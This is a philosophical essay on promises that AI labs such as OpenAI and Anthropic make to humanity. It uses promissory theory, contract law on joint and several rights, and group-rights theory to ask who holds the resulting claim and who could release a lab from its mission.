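# Promises to All of Humanity: Who Holds the Claim and Who Could Release an AI Lab from Its Mission

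## The promises AI labs have made and what releasing a promise means

Someone who makes a promise to humanity names everyone, rather than a particular person or group, as the party they will serve. The AI companies OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both state in their legal documents that they work for the benefit of humanity, which reads like a promise of this kind. Both now operate through Delaware public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose.

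The person who receives an ordinary promise can end the duty by telling the promiser they no longer have to keep it. Philosophers call this a release. Lawyers more often call it a waiver, a wider term that also covers forgiving a breach after the fact. When a promise is made to all of humanity, it is much less clear who could release the promiser. A company's board, a state attorney general, a court or a majority of voters might each try, but one could object that none of them is all of humanity, which includes many people not yet born.

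### What the companies wrote

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Its certificate of incorporation was filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015, and OpenAI later sent a copy to California's registry of charities with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). Under the certificate, OpenAI is "not organized for the private gain of any person", and its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to the purposes in Article Three. None of its income or assets may ever benefit a director, an officer or any other private person.

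Those purposes are to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, which "will benefit the public". The certificate does not mention humanity. That comes from the registration form, where OpenAI gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". In the certificate, "irrevocably" applies to the use of the property, and a promise to keep assets in charitable use is much narrower than a promise to make AI turn out well for everyone.

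OpenAI adopted broader language in 2018, when it published its Charter. The Charter says OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", benefits all of humanity. It also says, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is the strict duty of loyalty that the law imposes on someone who looks after another's affairs, such as a trustee. The Charter never uses the word "promise", but it uses "commit" or "committed" five times. Among other things, OpenAI committed to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it.

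OpenAI's mission today is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". By April 2025 this wording was also in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, as quoted in Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI restructured on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which has the same mission. Not for Private Gain's *November update* adds that the for-profit company's own certificate now contains the mission as its public benefit, because the attorneys general insisted on it. The wording has changed over the years, and Ebrahim's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* notes that the version on the nonprofit's 2024 tax form dropped "safely".

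Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. According to the filing, the company's certificate of incorporation states its public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors must balance that purpose against stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects.

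It matters whether these sentences promise a result or an effort. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors, in its prospectus, that it "cannot assure" them it will achieve its "Company Purpose". Such warnings are common in prospectuses, and this one does not withdraw the promise, since a person can promise to try without promising to succeed. But it does suggest that Anthropic's promise is best read as one to pursue humanity's benefit. OpenAI's verb, "ensure", sounds like a guarantee of the outcome, but no single company could guarantee that, and in its Charter OpenAI says only that it will "attempt" to build safe AGI itself.

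Whether declarations like these bind anyone is disputed. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, finds it hard to see how a duty to something as broad as humanity can "constrain, discipline, or bind at all", while *Not for Private Gain* argues that OpenAI's founders took on a legally enforceable duty to the public. Asking who could end the duty makes sense only if the duty exists, so what follows assumes that the declarations do bind.

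### Ann, Ben and Ben's mother

If Ann promises Ben that she will drive his mother to hospital, Ann is the promisor and Ben, who received the promise, is the promisee. His mother is a beneficiary because she gains if Ann keeps the promise, though Ann may never have spoken to her.

In articles of 1913 and 1917, the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld observed that lawyers use the word "right" for several different things, and he gave each its own name and counterpart. A claim is a right that another party do something, and its counterpart is that party's duty. Ben has a claim that Ann drive his mother, and Ann owes Ben the duty to do it; these are two descriptions of one relation. The duty is directed, meaning that Ann owes it to Ben in particular. If she stays in bed on Tuesday, she wrongs Ben, whereas a stranger who hears about it may think badly of her but has no complaint of his own. The Stanford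 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) contrasts the duty not to harm, which people owe to everyone alike, with a promissory duty, which they owe only to those to whom they made the promise.

A power, in Hohfeld's sense, is the standing to change who owes what to whom. Ann used one when she promised Ben the lift, because her promise created the duty to give it. Ben now has a power too, because he can end that duty by telling Ann, "Don't bother, my sister will take her." You have an immunity when someone else lacks the power to change what you owe or are owed. Ben has an immunity against Ann, because she cannot end her duty just by saying it has ended. If she could, her promise would have given him only a report of her current plans.

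Ben can release Ann from her promise, but she cannot release herself. Her husband cannot release her either, however sensible his reasons for wanting the car. Ben's brother can pass on a release if Ben asked him to, but if he calls Ann on his own initiative, she is still bound, even if he is right that Ben would not mind. If Ben falls into a coma on Monday, the duty stands, and there may be nobody who can end it.

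The mother is a harder case. She can refuse to get into the car, and then Ann need not take her, but only because the promise was always conditional on the mother's willingness. If she changes her mind an hour later, Ann should still drive her. If Ann had also told the mother "I'll take you", there would be two promisees, and Ben's call would free Ann only from what she owed Ben. And if the mother has sent away a taxi because she was counting on Ann, many people would say that she has a complaint of her own. Whether that complaint amounts to a claim depends on what makes someone a claim-holder, which theorists of rights disagree about.

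The companies' wording doesn't settle whether humanity is like Ben, to whom the promise was made, or like his mother, who was meant to benefit from it. "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" puts humanity in Ben's place, as the party to whom OpenAI owes the duty. So does a 2017 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which Not for Private Gain quotes, that OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole". The mission sentence and Anthropic's purpose clause are more like Ann's promise about the mother, because they name who is to benefit but leave open to whom the company owes it. Before Congress in 2023, Altman called humanity the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary". That sounds like the mother's position, but in trust law a beneficiary usually does hold claims against the trustee.

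One document from the restructuring fits the story of Ann and Ben much better. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists things OpenAI agreed to, including that the for-profit company's mission will be identical to the nonprofit's and that it will keep publishing the Charter. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, entered into it "on behalf of the People of the State of California". He is in Ben's position, and the public is in the mother's. The memorandum can end only with the written consent of both parties, so Bonta's office could, with OpenAI's agreement, release the company from everything on the list. It does not follow that his office could release the company from the mission. The memorandum restates the mission, but OpenAI had declared it years earlier to a much larger audience.

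### What a release is not

A company that stops doing what it promised will seldom claim that someone released it from the promise. It is more likely to give some other reason why it has done nothing wrong, and several of these reasons are easy to mistake for a release.

A justified breach is different from a release. On her way to fetch Ben's mother, Ann comes upon a road accident and stays with the injured driver. Nearly everyone would say she did right, but she should still ring Ben to explain, perhaps pay for a taxi, and drive his mother in the afternoon if the hospital will still see her. If Ben had released her, she would owe none of this. The philosopher John Rawls put the exceptions into the rule of promising. In his version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a person who promises to do something is to do it "unless certain excusing conditions obtain", though he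 did not go into much detail about what they are. On that account, one might deny that Ann broke her word at all. Either way, the accident excuses her without any decision by Ben.

Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 because it had "tried and failed enough to raise the money as a nonprofit". If that is true, it is relevant to whether the change was justified, but not to whether anyone with the power to do so had released OpenAI from working free of investors. OpenAI also weakened this argument when it announced the change, because it described itself as committed to the mission "regardless of how the world evolves". A promisor who says that gives up in advance at least some appeals to changed circumstances.

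A promise can also expire under its own terms, without anyone exercising a power to end it. Once Ann has driven the mother to Tuesday's appointment, she has nothing left to do. Neither company's mission has an end date, and Anthropic's, with its "long-term benefit" and its "maintenance" of AI, looks open-ended. OpenAI's Charter does include something like a condition for completion, because OpenAI will "consider our mission fulfilled" if its work helps others to bring about the same outcome. But if OpenAI declared that it had met this condition, its belief would be no more conclusive than Ann's belief that she had gone to the right hospital. Winding the company up would not clearly end the promise either. Under the 2015 certificate, any assets left at dissolution go to another tax-exempt charity or to a government for a public purpose, so the dedication of the property would continue after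 OpenAI was gone, though in a looser form.

A promisor can also reinterpret a promise, keeping the words but changing what she takes them to mean. Ann sends a taxi, reasoning that the point was always to get the mother to hospital. Whether she is right depends on whether Ben would have understood the promise that way when he accepted it. If he would not have, Ann has replaced one duty with another without his permission, which is what his immunity was supposed to protect him from. In a letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) first gave the mission in its usual form and then wrote of ensuring that AI's breakthroughs "benefit the most people possible". A technology that enriched seven billion people and ruined the rest might satisfy the second wording but would fail the first. The second wording may be only loose drafting in a single sentence, but a company that came to act on it would have changed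 its duty without asking anyone.

Not every revision is suspect. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that OpenAI must be "prepared to update our positions as we learn more" and promised to be open about when and why its operating principles change. This applied only to the principles, and he restated the mission above them unchanged. Revisions can also make a duty stricter, which a promisor can do without anyone's permission. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises an OpenAI essay of 30 November 2026, in which the company concludes that it would prefer not to build superintelligence if doing so meant that humans lost control over the future.

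The vaguer a promise is, the more room a company has to reinterpret it. As Anthropic was preparing its share sale, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that experts think the company's governance gives it wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. Outsiders could then struggle to tell a company that interprets its mission broadly from one that has dropped it.

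Finally, a claim-holder can lose the ability to sue. Suppose Ann owes Ben money and he waits too long to go to court. In many legal systems, the time limit on lawsuits stops him from suing but doesn't cancel the debt, so if Ann pays later, she is settling what she owes, not making a gift. Other people never had the ability to sue. Latsonas points out that a charity's donors and intended beneficiaries cannot go to court to demand that it use the money as they expected. Enforcement is mostly left to attorneys general, though shareholders may also sue in a public benefit corporation.

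A promise can give someone a right that nobody can enforce. Ben could probably never have sued over the lift to hospital, but Ann still owed it to him. Not for Private Gain comes close to saying that a right nobody can enforce is no right. It opposed a plan that would have taken control of OpenAI away from the nonprofit, though the nonprofit kept control in the version OpenAI completed. It treated the loss of enforcement by elected officials as part of the loss of the duty itself. That may be right for duties that exist only in law.

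The California Attorney General agreed in the memorandum not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, provided that what the company had told his office was complete and accurate. The memorandum ends with the statement that he "reserves all rights and waives none". An official who decides not to fight a transaction gives up one way of enforcing the promise but does not release the company from it.

A release happens only when someone with the power to grant it does so. In Ann's case that person also holds the claim, but this may not always be so. Most people would say that a baby has a claim to be fed by its parents, though some theorists deny this, and a baby cannot release anyone from anything. A guardian can make many decisions for the child without coming to own the child's claims. So OpenAI's and Anthropic's declarations raise two questions, which may have different answers. Who holds the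 claim that the companies' words created? And who, if anyone, has the power to release them from it?

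## A promise to each person or to humankind as one body

A teacher tells her class of thirty, "I'll take you to the zoo on Friday." She may have made thirty promises, one to each pupil, or a single promise to the class. Usually the difference wouldn't matter, but suppose she finds out on Thursday that the minibus has only 28 seats. If she promised each pupil, the two she leaves behind both have a complaint, and the other 28 can't excuse her by voting that it's fine. If she promised the class, perhaps the class can release her by a vote, and the two who were outvoted have no complaint.

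"Humanity" is ambiguous in the same way. On the distributive reading, a lab that promises to benefit humanity makes a promise to each human being, and each of them holds a separate claim. On the collective reading, the lab makes one promise to humankind as a body, which holds a single claim.

Whom the lab made its promise to is a separate question from what it promised. A teacher could promise each parent that the class's average mark will go up, or promise the head teacher that every pupil will pass. Under the first promise, a parent has no complaint if his own child does badly while the average rises. Under the second, the head teacher has a complaint if one child fails, although nobody promised that child anything. So a lab could owe each person an improvement in the total, or owe humankind as a body an improvement for each person.

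### The companies' wording

OpenAI's phrase "benefits all of humanity" is a little unclear about who has to gain. "The new hall benefits the orchestra" can be true even if one cellist is worse off, but "the new hall benefits all of the orchestra" sounds false in that case. So "all of" suggests that each person has to gain.

OpenAI's 2017 registration form used the phrase "humanity as a whole", which sounds more like a single body that can do well while some of its members do badly. Willison, a software developer, compared the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings and found that the 2024 version dropped "safely" and changed "humanity" to "all of humanity". The added "all of" is weak evidence that the promise changed, because the Charter had used "all of humanity" since 2018 and the 2024 revision removed nearly everything else in the statement.

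In the Charter, OpenAI also commits to using any influence it gets over AGI "for the benefit of all", where "all" most naturally means all people. But the heading above that commitment is "Broadly distributed benefits", and benefits can be broad without reaching everybody. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, announced the company's restructuring under the title *Built to benefit everyone*. "Everyone" is very hard to read collectively, but he used it in a headline and went back to "all of humanity" in the text.

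Anthropic's "long-term benefit of humanity" fits the collective reading better. If "long-term" means centuries, no individual lives long enough to benefit throughout, so the beneficiary seems to be humankind, whose members keep changing. The phrase could also cover each person who will ever live, but that would be an odd way to put it.

The Charter's sentence about a fiduciary duty to humanity can mean a duty to each person or to humankind as one body, because fiduciary duties can take either form. A trustee who manages money for five cousins owes duties to each cousin. A director of an English company owes duties to the company, and generally not to its individual shareholders.

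### 8.1 billion people gain and 100 million lose

Suppose the world has 8.2 billion people, and a lab is considering a policy for selling access to AGI that would leave 8.1 billion of them $1,000 better off and the other 100 million $20,000 worse off. The gains come to $8.1 trillion and the losses to $2 trillion, so humanity would be $6.1 trillion richer, an average of about $744 per person. There are 81 winners for every loser, so humanity would still be richer in total as long as each loser lost less than $81,000.

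Whether this policy breaks the lab's promise depends on both the promisee and the content:

| To whom the lab made the promise | What it promised | Does the policy break the promise? | Whom does the breach wrong? | Whose release would the lab need first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person | That this person will gain | Yes | The 100 million losers | Each of the 100 million |
| Each person | That everyone will gain | Yes | All 8.2 billion | Each of the 8.2 billion |
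| Each person | That the total or average will rise | No | Nobody | Nobody's |
| Humankind | That everyone will gain | Yes | Humankind | Humankind's |
| Humankind | That the total or average will rise | No | Nobody | Nobody's |

The top two rows are easy to confuse. If the lab promised you only that you would gain, and you do, you have no complaint of your own. If it promised you that everyone would gain, and some people lose, it has broken its promise to you as well, even though you are $1,000 richer. Your complaint seems much weaker than a loser's, but the losers can't settle it for you. "Benefits all of humanity" sounds more like the promise about everyone.

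If the lab promised humankind as a whole that everyone would gain, the losers are like Ben's mother, because the promise was about them but they don't hold the claim. Humankind holds it, and if humankind could make decisions, it might release the lab even if all 100 million losers objected. That is a strange way to protect people the promise covers. On the distributive reading, the lab made its promise to each person, so no majority can release it from what it owes the losers. If 8.1 billion people agree to a release, they give up only their own claims.

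If the lab promised only to raise the total, the people who lose under this policy have no complaint under the promise, though they may still have one under the general duty not to cause harm. The lab needs no release to adopt the policy. It would still need a release to give up the mission altogether, either from each of the 8.2 billion people or from humankind as one body, depending on whom it promised.

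A strict promise that each person will gain seems nearly impossible to keep, because almost anything a large company does leaves somebody worse off. It is easier to keep if the losses are in money, because the winners could compensate the losers. Taking $247 from each winner would repay the losers in full, and another cent or two would put every loser a dollar ahead. A lab can't tax the winners, but it could price its products with this in mind. If some of the 100 million die, no payment can make up for their loss.

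The lab might also say that it promised each person a good prospect. If nobody can tell beforehand who will lose, everyone has an 81 in 82 chance of winning, and the policy is worth about $744 to each person in expectation. This defence is reasonable when the losses fall at random, but bad when the lab could have named the losers in advance, for instance because they all work in a trade that its product replaces.

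The companies' wording also doesn't settle whether "worse off" means compared with before or compared with how people would otherwise have fared. Suppose a rival would have built the same technology and cost the same people the same $20,000. Then 100 million people are worse off than they were last year, but the lab's policy has made nobody worse off than they would have been without it.

### When several people receive one promise

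For centuries, contract lawyers have dealt with the smaller problem of a promise made to several people. Suppose Ann promises both Ben and his brother that she will drive their mother to hospital, and Ben rings to cancel. Under ordinary morality, it seems that Ann no longer owes Ben the lift but still owes it to his brother.

Lawyers call rights like these "several", meaning separate. According to Clark's *Handbook Of The Law Of Contracts*, when one party is bound to a group of people severally, each of them has a separate right to enforce the promise. But promisees can also hold a right jointly. Clark adds that one of them can then release the debt without the others joining in, and the release binds them all. If this rule applied to Ann, Ben's call would have ended the whole duty.

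Sections 297 to 299 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American contract law, set out the modern version. Under section 297, the parties' intention determines whether the promisor promised the same performance to everyone or a separate performance to each. Rights to the same performance are normally joint, unless the parties showed a different intention or the promisees have distinct interests. Under section 298, the promisor can insist that all the surviving joint promisees take part in a lawsuit, though one of them can usually sue in the name of all. Under section 299, any joint promisee can discharge the promisor by accepting performance or granting a release, unless an agreement limits that power.

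Williston's *The Law Of Contracts*, an older treatise, gives the idea behind these rules, which is that the law can treat several promisees "as a unit". This is close to the collective reading, except that the individuals hold one right between them without having to form an organised group.

A promise to benefit humanity with AGI looks at first like a good candidate for a joint right, because the lab offers one performance for the good of everybody. The Louisiana Legislature's *Joint obligations for obligors or obligees* (1984) similarly treats an obligation as joint when it calls for one performance for the common benefit of several people, none of whom is entitled to all of it.

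Under the American rule, however, any one of 8.2 billion people could then release the lab. Altman, as one of them, could release OpenAI himself. Any one person could also sue in everyone's name, which is almost as odd. Williston notes that at common law even a promisee who was abroad had to be included in the suit, since the others had implied authority to use his name. Performance raises the same problem, because under California's Civil Code, as quoted in a court opinion on FindLaw, an obligation to several people is "extinguished by performance rendered to any of them". That works tolerably for a debt, since the creditor who is paid can share the money, but a lab that had cured one person's illness could not claim to have benefited humanity.

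The rule makes more sense among people who chose to deal with the promisor together. Page's example in *The Law Of Contracts* is a business partnership, where one partner's release binds the others. Partners chose each other and have to answer to each other afterwards. Even so, Page reports that courts of equity would set aside a release that one promisee gave in collusion with the promisor to cheat the rest, which would presumably invalidate Altman's. To decide whether rights are joint at all, Page looks to the promisees' interests and the parties' intention, and presumes a joint right when the promisees together gave something in return for the promise. Humanity gave OpenAI nothing in return, except perhaps the nonprofit's tax exemption, which came from American taxpayers. The 100 million losers also have quite different interests from the winners. The best legal analogy is therefore probably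 several rights, which each person holds separately, so nobody could release the lab on anyone else's behalf.

Other lawyers use "joint" in nearly the opposite sense. In UNIDROIT's *Plurality of Obligors and of Obligees*, part of a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, claims are joint when all the holders must demand performance together. Suppose three banks lend a company $12 million. One bank could cancel the entire debt if their rights were joint in the American sense, but could not even demand repayment alone if their claims were joint in UNIDROIT's sense. If release also requires all the holders, as one would expect, and humanity held such a claim against an AI lab, one person's refusal would keep the lab bound.

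If each person holds a separate right, a full release is almost as hard to obtain as it would be if humankind held one right as a single body. Each person's release would be valid, but only for that person. Recording one release every second, day and night, would take about 260 years for 8.2 billion people, longer than any of them will live.

People might be best protected if anyone could demand the whole performance but give up only their own claim. UNIDROIT partly provides this with its "joint and several" category, in which each holder can claim the whole. But under the old common law, according to the *Joint Promisees* part of Clark's handbook, promisees of the same matter had to be entitled either jointly or severally, never both.

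### People who have never heard of OpenAI

Many of the 8.2 billion people in these examples have never heard of OpenAI, including Clara, who farms in a village with no internet access. If Ann says "I'll drive you on Tuesday" to an empty kitchen, she has not promised anybody anything. Philosophers call what the other party must contribute before there is a promise "uptake", and they disagree about how much is required.

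The German philosopher Adolf Reinach set a relatively modest condition for promises, which he classed among the acts that need to be heard. You can make a resolution silently, but a promise has to reach the person you address it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adolf Reinach* credits his 1913 monograph on the foundations of civil law with anticipating later theories of speech acts, which are things people do by speaking, such as ordering or apologising.

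On this view Clara is not yet a promisee, but she may become one if her nephew tells her what OpenAI declared. A distributive promise to humanity would then be owed to more people as news of it spread. Babies would not become promisees until they could understand the promise. People not yet born are a harder case, because they do not yet exist to be told.

The seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argues in *On Promises* that a promise conveys a right only if the promisee accepts it, as with a transfer of property, so hearing the promise isn't enough. A prior request counts as acceptance, and when the promise is a gift, he thinks it better to presume that the promisee need not tell the promisor he has accepted. A reader of the Charter could therefore accept its promise without writing to the company. Clara hasn't accepted, and until she does, the lab can withdraw its promise to her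 without injustice. If she dies first, her children can't accept in her place. They would need to be addressees themselves, which they may well be if the promise is to humanity.

Grotius allows for a duty that doesn't depend on Clara. He distinguishes a promise that gives someone a right from a firm declaration that binds the speaker but gives nobody a right to demand performance. He compares this second kind of duty to compassion and gratitude. If the labs' statements are like that, neither Clara nor anyone else can have a claim under them, and it is hard to see who could release the lab. Grotius also mentions that under Roman law a promise to the state could not be revoked even before it was accepted. He attributes this to legal rules alone, so it is more a model for what a legislature could do about a lab's mission than a reason to think the mission is already irrevocable.

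Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, gives a modern case that is closer to a lab's public declaration. She imagines taking out an advertisement in the Boston Globe that invites all residents of the area to rely on her going to bed before midnight every night in October. She doubts that this gives them her word. Some never see the advertisement, and many of those who do will think, "Who cares when she goes to bed?" Giving your word, she argues, requires the other person to receive and accept your invitation to rely on it. The promisor gives the promisee a power, and the promisee creates the claim by using it. On that account, OpenAI's Charter would be billions of open invitations, and Clara, who has not received hers, would not yet have a claim.

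Thomson's account is awkward for the lab's critics too. She imagines telephoning someone to swear that she will eat her spinach, and getting the reply "I don't believe a word you say!" She concludes that she isn't bound. If the same goes for OpenAI, then its admirers hold a claim against it but the people who trust it least do not, which seems backwards.

Shiffrin (2007), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, takes Thomson to mean distrust of the speaker's sincerity, so someone who thinks that the company means well but will fail can still be a promisee. Shiffrin also argues directly that a promisee need not expect performance. In her example, Hedda sincerely promises Harold to keep an embarrassing secret, and he tells her that he is nearly certain she will gossip. Hedda is still bound, since it would be odd if Harold's low opinion of her entitled her to gossip.

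Shiffrin also thinks that requiring acceptance asks too much. People have an interest in not having promises forced on them, but protecting it requires only a right to reject the promise, with an easy opportunity to do so, or to waive performance later. Clara hasn't rejected the promise, but she hasn't had the opportunity to, and Shiffrin allows that it may be reasonable to require that a promisee receive and understand the promise. So a non-rejection condition probably leaves Clara out until her nephew comes home, even though it sounds as if it would include everyone by default.

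It does include the many people who have heard of the mission and never thought about it. One might object that a stranger's promise shouldn't bind merely because nobody objected. Shiffrin discusses a case from the legal philosopher Charles Fried, in which strangers send you a note promising to have only two children. She suggests reading such a note as conditional, so that they promise only if you accept. This reading is for cases where the recipient has no connection with the promisor or the thing promised. Most people would care a good deal about whether AGI benefits them, so the labs' declarations don't need to be read as conditional.

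Campaign promises are a better comparison, since politicians also make them to millions of strangers. Shiffrin notes that people rarely deny that these are promises, although the audience doesn't seem to accept them, and she wonders whether being able to vote on the candidate could count as an opportunity to reject the promise. Humanity has no vote on OpenAI's board. Someone who thinks nobody should build AGI could write to the company and reject its promise, but it isn't clear why they would, since they would still rather benefit from AGI if the company went ahead anyway.

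A stricter uptake requirement makes it easier for a lab to get out of its promise, because the lab needs no release from people who never became promisees. Under Grotius's rule, it could withdraw the offer from everyone who hadn't yet accepted. If Clara's claim seems too important to depend on whether she hears about the promise, that may be a reason to think her claim doesn't come from being a promisee. She would then be more like Ben's mother, who could benefit from a promise she had never heard about.

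If the promise is made to humankind as one body, each of the 8.2 billion people alive need not have heard it, but someone has to hear and accept it for humankind. Rob Bonta did this for the people of California, about one in two hundred of the world's population, when he entered into the memorandum with OpenAI, but nobody holds a comparable office for everyone else.

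## Whether an unorganised group can hold a claim

Twelve strangers are waiting at a bus stop when the driver of a full bus calls out, "I'll come back for you in ten minutes." If he doesn't come back, he lets down each of the twelve, but it would be odd to say he also lets down the queue itself. Suppose instead he had promised the town's football club a lift to Saturday's match. He would still owe the club the lift even if half the players left by Friday, and the club's secretary could ring him to cancel.

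If a lab made one promise to humankind as a body, a lot depends on whether humankind is more like a queue or a club. The American philosopher Peter French called people at a bus stop an aggregate, a mere collection of individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* explains that he contrasted aggregates with conglomerates, such as the Red Cross and the US Congress, which have rules, offices and procedures for making decisions. A conglomerate can have rights that aren't just the sum of its members' rights. French thought that saying an aggregate has a right can only mean that the people in it do.

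The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group is an agent if it has beliefs and preferences about the issues it faces and acts on them. List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009) use this theory in *Can there be a global demos?* to ask whether the world's population could govern itself. They say that people who happen to share a subway carriage are not usually an agent, though they could become one if they organised themselves. List and Pettit don't think agency is enough for having rights, since a robot could be an agent. The group must also be able to take on and honour obligations to others. A company can do this, which is why OpenAI can make promises.

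Humankind can't make decisions as a club does. The United Nations has offices and voting rules, but its members are states, and OpenAI didn't address its promise to them. Dwight Newman, another theorist of group rights, asks whether a group remains the same group when its membership changes, which a queue doesn't. Humankind seems to, as a club does, even though hundreds of millions of the people alive when OpenAI published its Charter in 2018 have since died. We think of nations in the same way, and the Poles were still a nation during the long periods when they had no independent state.

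### One right that people hold together

The political philosopher Peter Jones distinguished two conceptions of a group right. On the corporate conception, the group holds the right as a single entity, much as a person would. On the collective conception, the members hold the right together and none of them has it alone. A promise to humankind as one body could create either kind of right, since both would be a single claim. Jones's "collective conception" is therefore narrower than the collective reading of the promise, and to avoid confusing them I will call a right of his second kind a joint claim.

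A joint claim in this sense is different from a joint right in American contract law, which any one holder can give away. *Group rights and shared interests* compares a joint claim to moving a heavy piece of furniture, which takes every mover's effort. If joint claims work like this, Altman could not release OpenAI by himself.

On the corporate conception, humankind has a moral standing of its own, beyond that of individual people. Many philosophers reject this, including Michael Hartney, who holds that only the lives of individual human beings have ultimate value. The conception also implies that Clara's objection to giving up the claim might not count for anything, because the claim would belong to humankind as an entity and not to her. A joint claim avoids both problems because it relies only on the moral standing of the people who hold it. They don't need to be organised either, which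 makes this the more promising account for humanity.

### Raz's three conditions

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the most influential account of group rights in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with pedestrians in a city with dangerous traffic. One pedestrian's interest in safe walkways isn't enough to oblige the city to build them, but the interests of all the pedestrians together may be. If so, the pedestrians jointly hold a right to the walkways, though they have no committee and most of them have never met.

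Raz's first condition is that some interest of human beings justifies holding someone to a duty. People have an interest in how advanced AI turns out, since it could cure their illnesses or kill them. But that may not justify a duty as demanding as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, because the interest has to outweigh the burden on whoever bears the duty. The promise helps here, because a company that volunteered for a burden has little ground to object to it. The condition doesn't require a promise, though, so a rival that had promised nothing might have a similar, if lighter, duty. And if the claim rests on people's interests, some of it might remain even after OpenAI was released from its promise.

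The second condition is that people have an interest in a public good as members of a group, and that the right is a right to that good. A public good is one that nobody in the group can be shut out of, and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for the others. Safety from an AI catastrophe fits this well, because it protects everyone, including people who never paid for a subscription. A ChatGPT account doesn't fit, because OpenAI can refuse to give you one. So only part of OpenAI's mission meets this condition. Humankind could have a joint claim that the company develop AGI safely, but people's claims to a share of the money or to use the product would have to be separate.

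One might also doubt that being human is the sort of membership Raz had in mind. But according to the encyclopedia, a shared interest can itself make people a group, as it does for the pedestrians.

The third condition is that no single member's interest is enough to justify the duty. Suppose a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and a lab could remove the risk by spending another $1 billion on tests. If Clara were the only person at risk, few people would say the lab owed her the tests. But with 8.2 billion people at risk, the expected number of deaths is 8,200, and the tests cost about $122,000 for each death they prevent in expectation. The lab plausibly has a duty to run them, but only everyone's interests together can justify that duty. Raz holds that a group's size affects both whether it has a right and how weighty that right is, so humankind's joint claim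 would be about as weighty as such a claim can be.

If the model had a one-in-ten chance of killing Clara, her interest alone would be enough to give the lab a duty not to release it. The third condition then fails, and she has a claim of her own instead of a share in a joint one. So as the danger to each person grows, separate claims replace joint ones, and no majority can give up those separate claims.

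### Whether the joint claim is just many separate claims

*Group rights and shared interests* questions whether a joint claim can come from individual interests. It compares many people sharing an interest to an orchestra in which everyone plays the same note, which only makes the note louder. Enough weak interests may add up to a duty, but it doesn't follow that the people hold one right between them. For example, a journalist's right not to reveal her sources rests partly on the public's interest in the news, but the right is hers, not the public's. One person's interest in clean air is probably too weak to justify a duty to clean it, but the paper argues that people have separate rights to clean air because each of them benefits separately.

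I think the joint claim to safety faces a strong objection. If a lab avoids a catastrophe, Clara and Ben each survive, and each benefits whether or not the other does. On this view, 8.2 billion people hold separate claims to be safe, and "humanity's claim" is just shorthand for them.

The best reply is that people can enjoy some goods only together. Denise Réaume calls these participatory goods, gives friendship and team games as examples, and argues that any right to such a good must belong to a group. The closest example in the labs' missions is human control over the future, which OpenAI has said it would put ahead of building superintelligence. Clara doesn't control the future now, so if humans lost control of it, the loss would be hard to divide into a share for her and a share for Ben. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about a people choosing its own government, which isn't the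 same as many individuals making choices about their own lives.

Humankind has never governed itself as one people. It is divided into about 200 states that often act against each other, so there may be no joint activity for a lab to interfere with. People could still lose the chance to decide things together later. No one person owns that chance, but it's less obvious that anyone has a right to it.

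*Group rights and shared interests* raises another problem. If every member is necessary for holding a joint right, the right should disappear whenever a member dies, and people die every second. The encyclopedia's answer is that we may have to get used to groups whose membership keeps changing, and that this matters little as long as their interests stay much the same. That works for the pedestrians, because the city's duty depends on who is walking there now, but less well for a promise, which is made to a particular party at a particular time. The corporate conception handles this better, because OpenAI would have made its promise to humankind, which still exists when individual members die.

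### Duties that fall on everyone

If humankind can have duties, perhaps it can have claims too. A sceptic might object that a universal right to enough food would create a duty that falls on nobody in particular, which is impossible. In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, the philosopher Wringe suggests that the duty could fall on humankind, or more precisely on all the rational agents alive at a given time, as an "obligation-bearer of last resort". The obvious objection is that only agents can have duties, and humankind isn't one.

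Part of his answer is that a potential agent may be enough. You still owe me money if you have none on you, as long as you can go to the bank, and people who aren't yet organised may be able to organise themselves. He also accepts that a statement about a duty must address someone whose behaviour it could change, but denies that this must be whoever has the duty. If small children ought to keep quiet in a theatre, their parents are the ones to tell. In the same way, the German people may have had a duty in 1945 to put Nazi leaders on trial, even though they had no working state. No individual German could hold a trial, but individuals could help set up a legal system that could.

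Other philosophers defend similar conclusions about duties. Schwenkenbecher, in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, argues that people in an unstructured group can hold a duty jointly even though the group isn't an agent. Such a joint duty is the counterpart of Jones's joint claim. *Distributing Collective Obligation* proposes that an unstructured group has a duty if its members are each obliged to be ready to do their part and their readiness makes it likely enough that the group will act.

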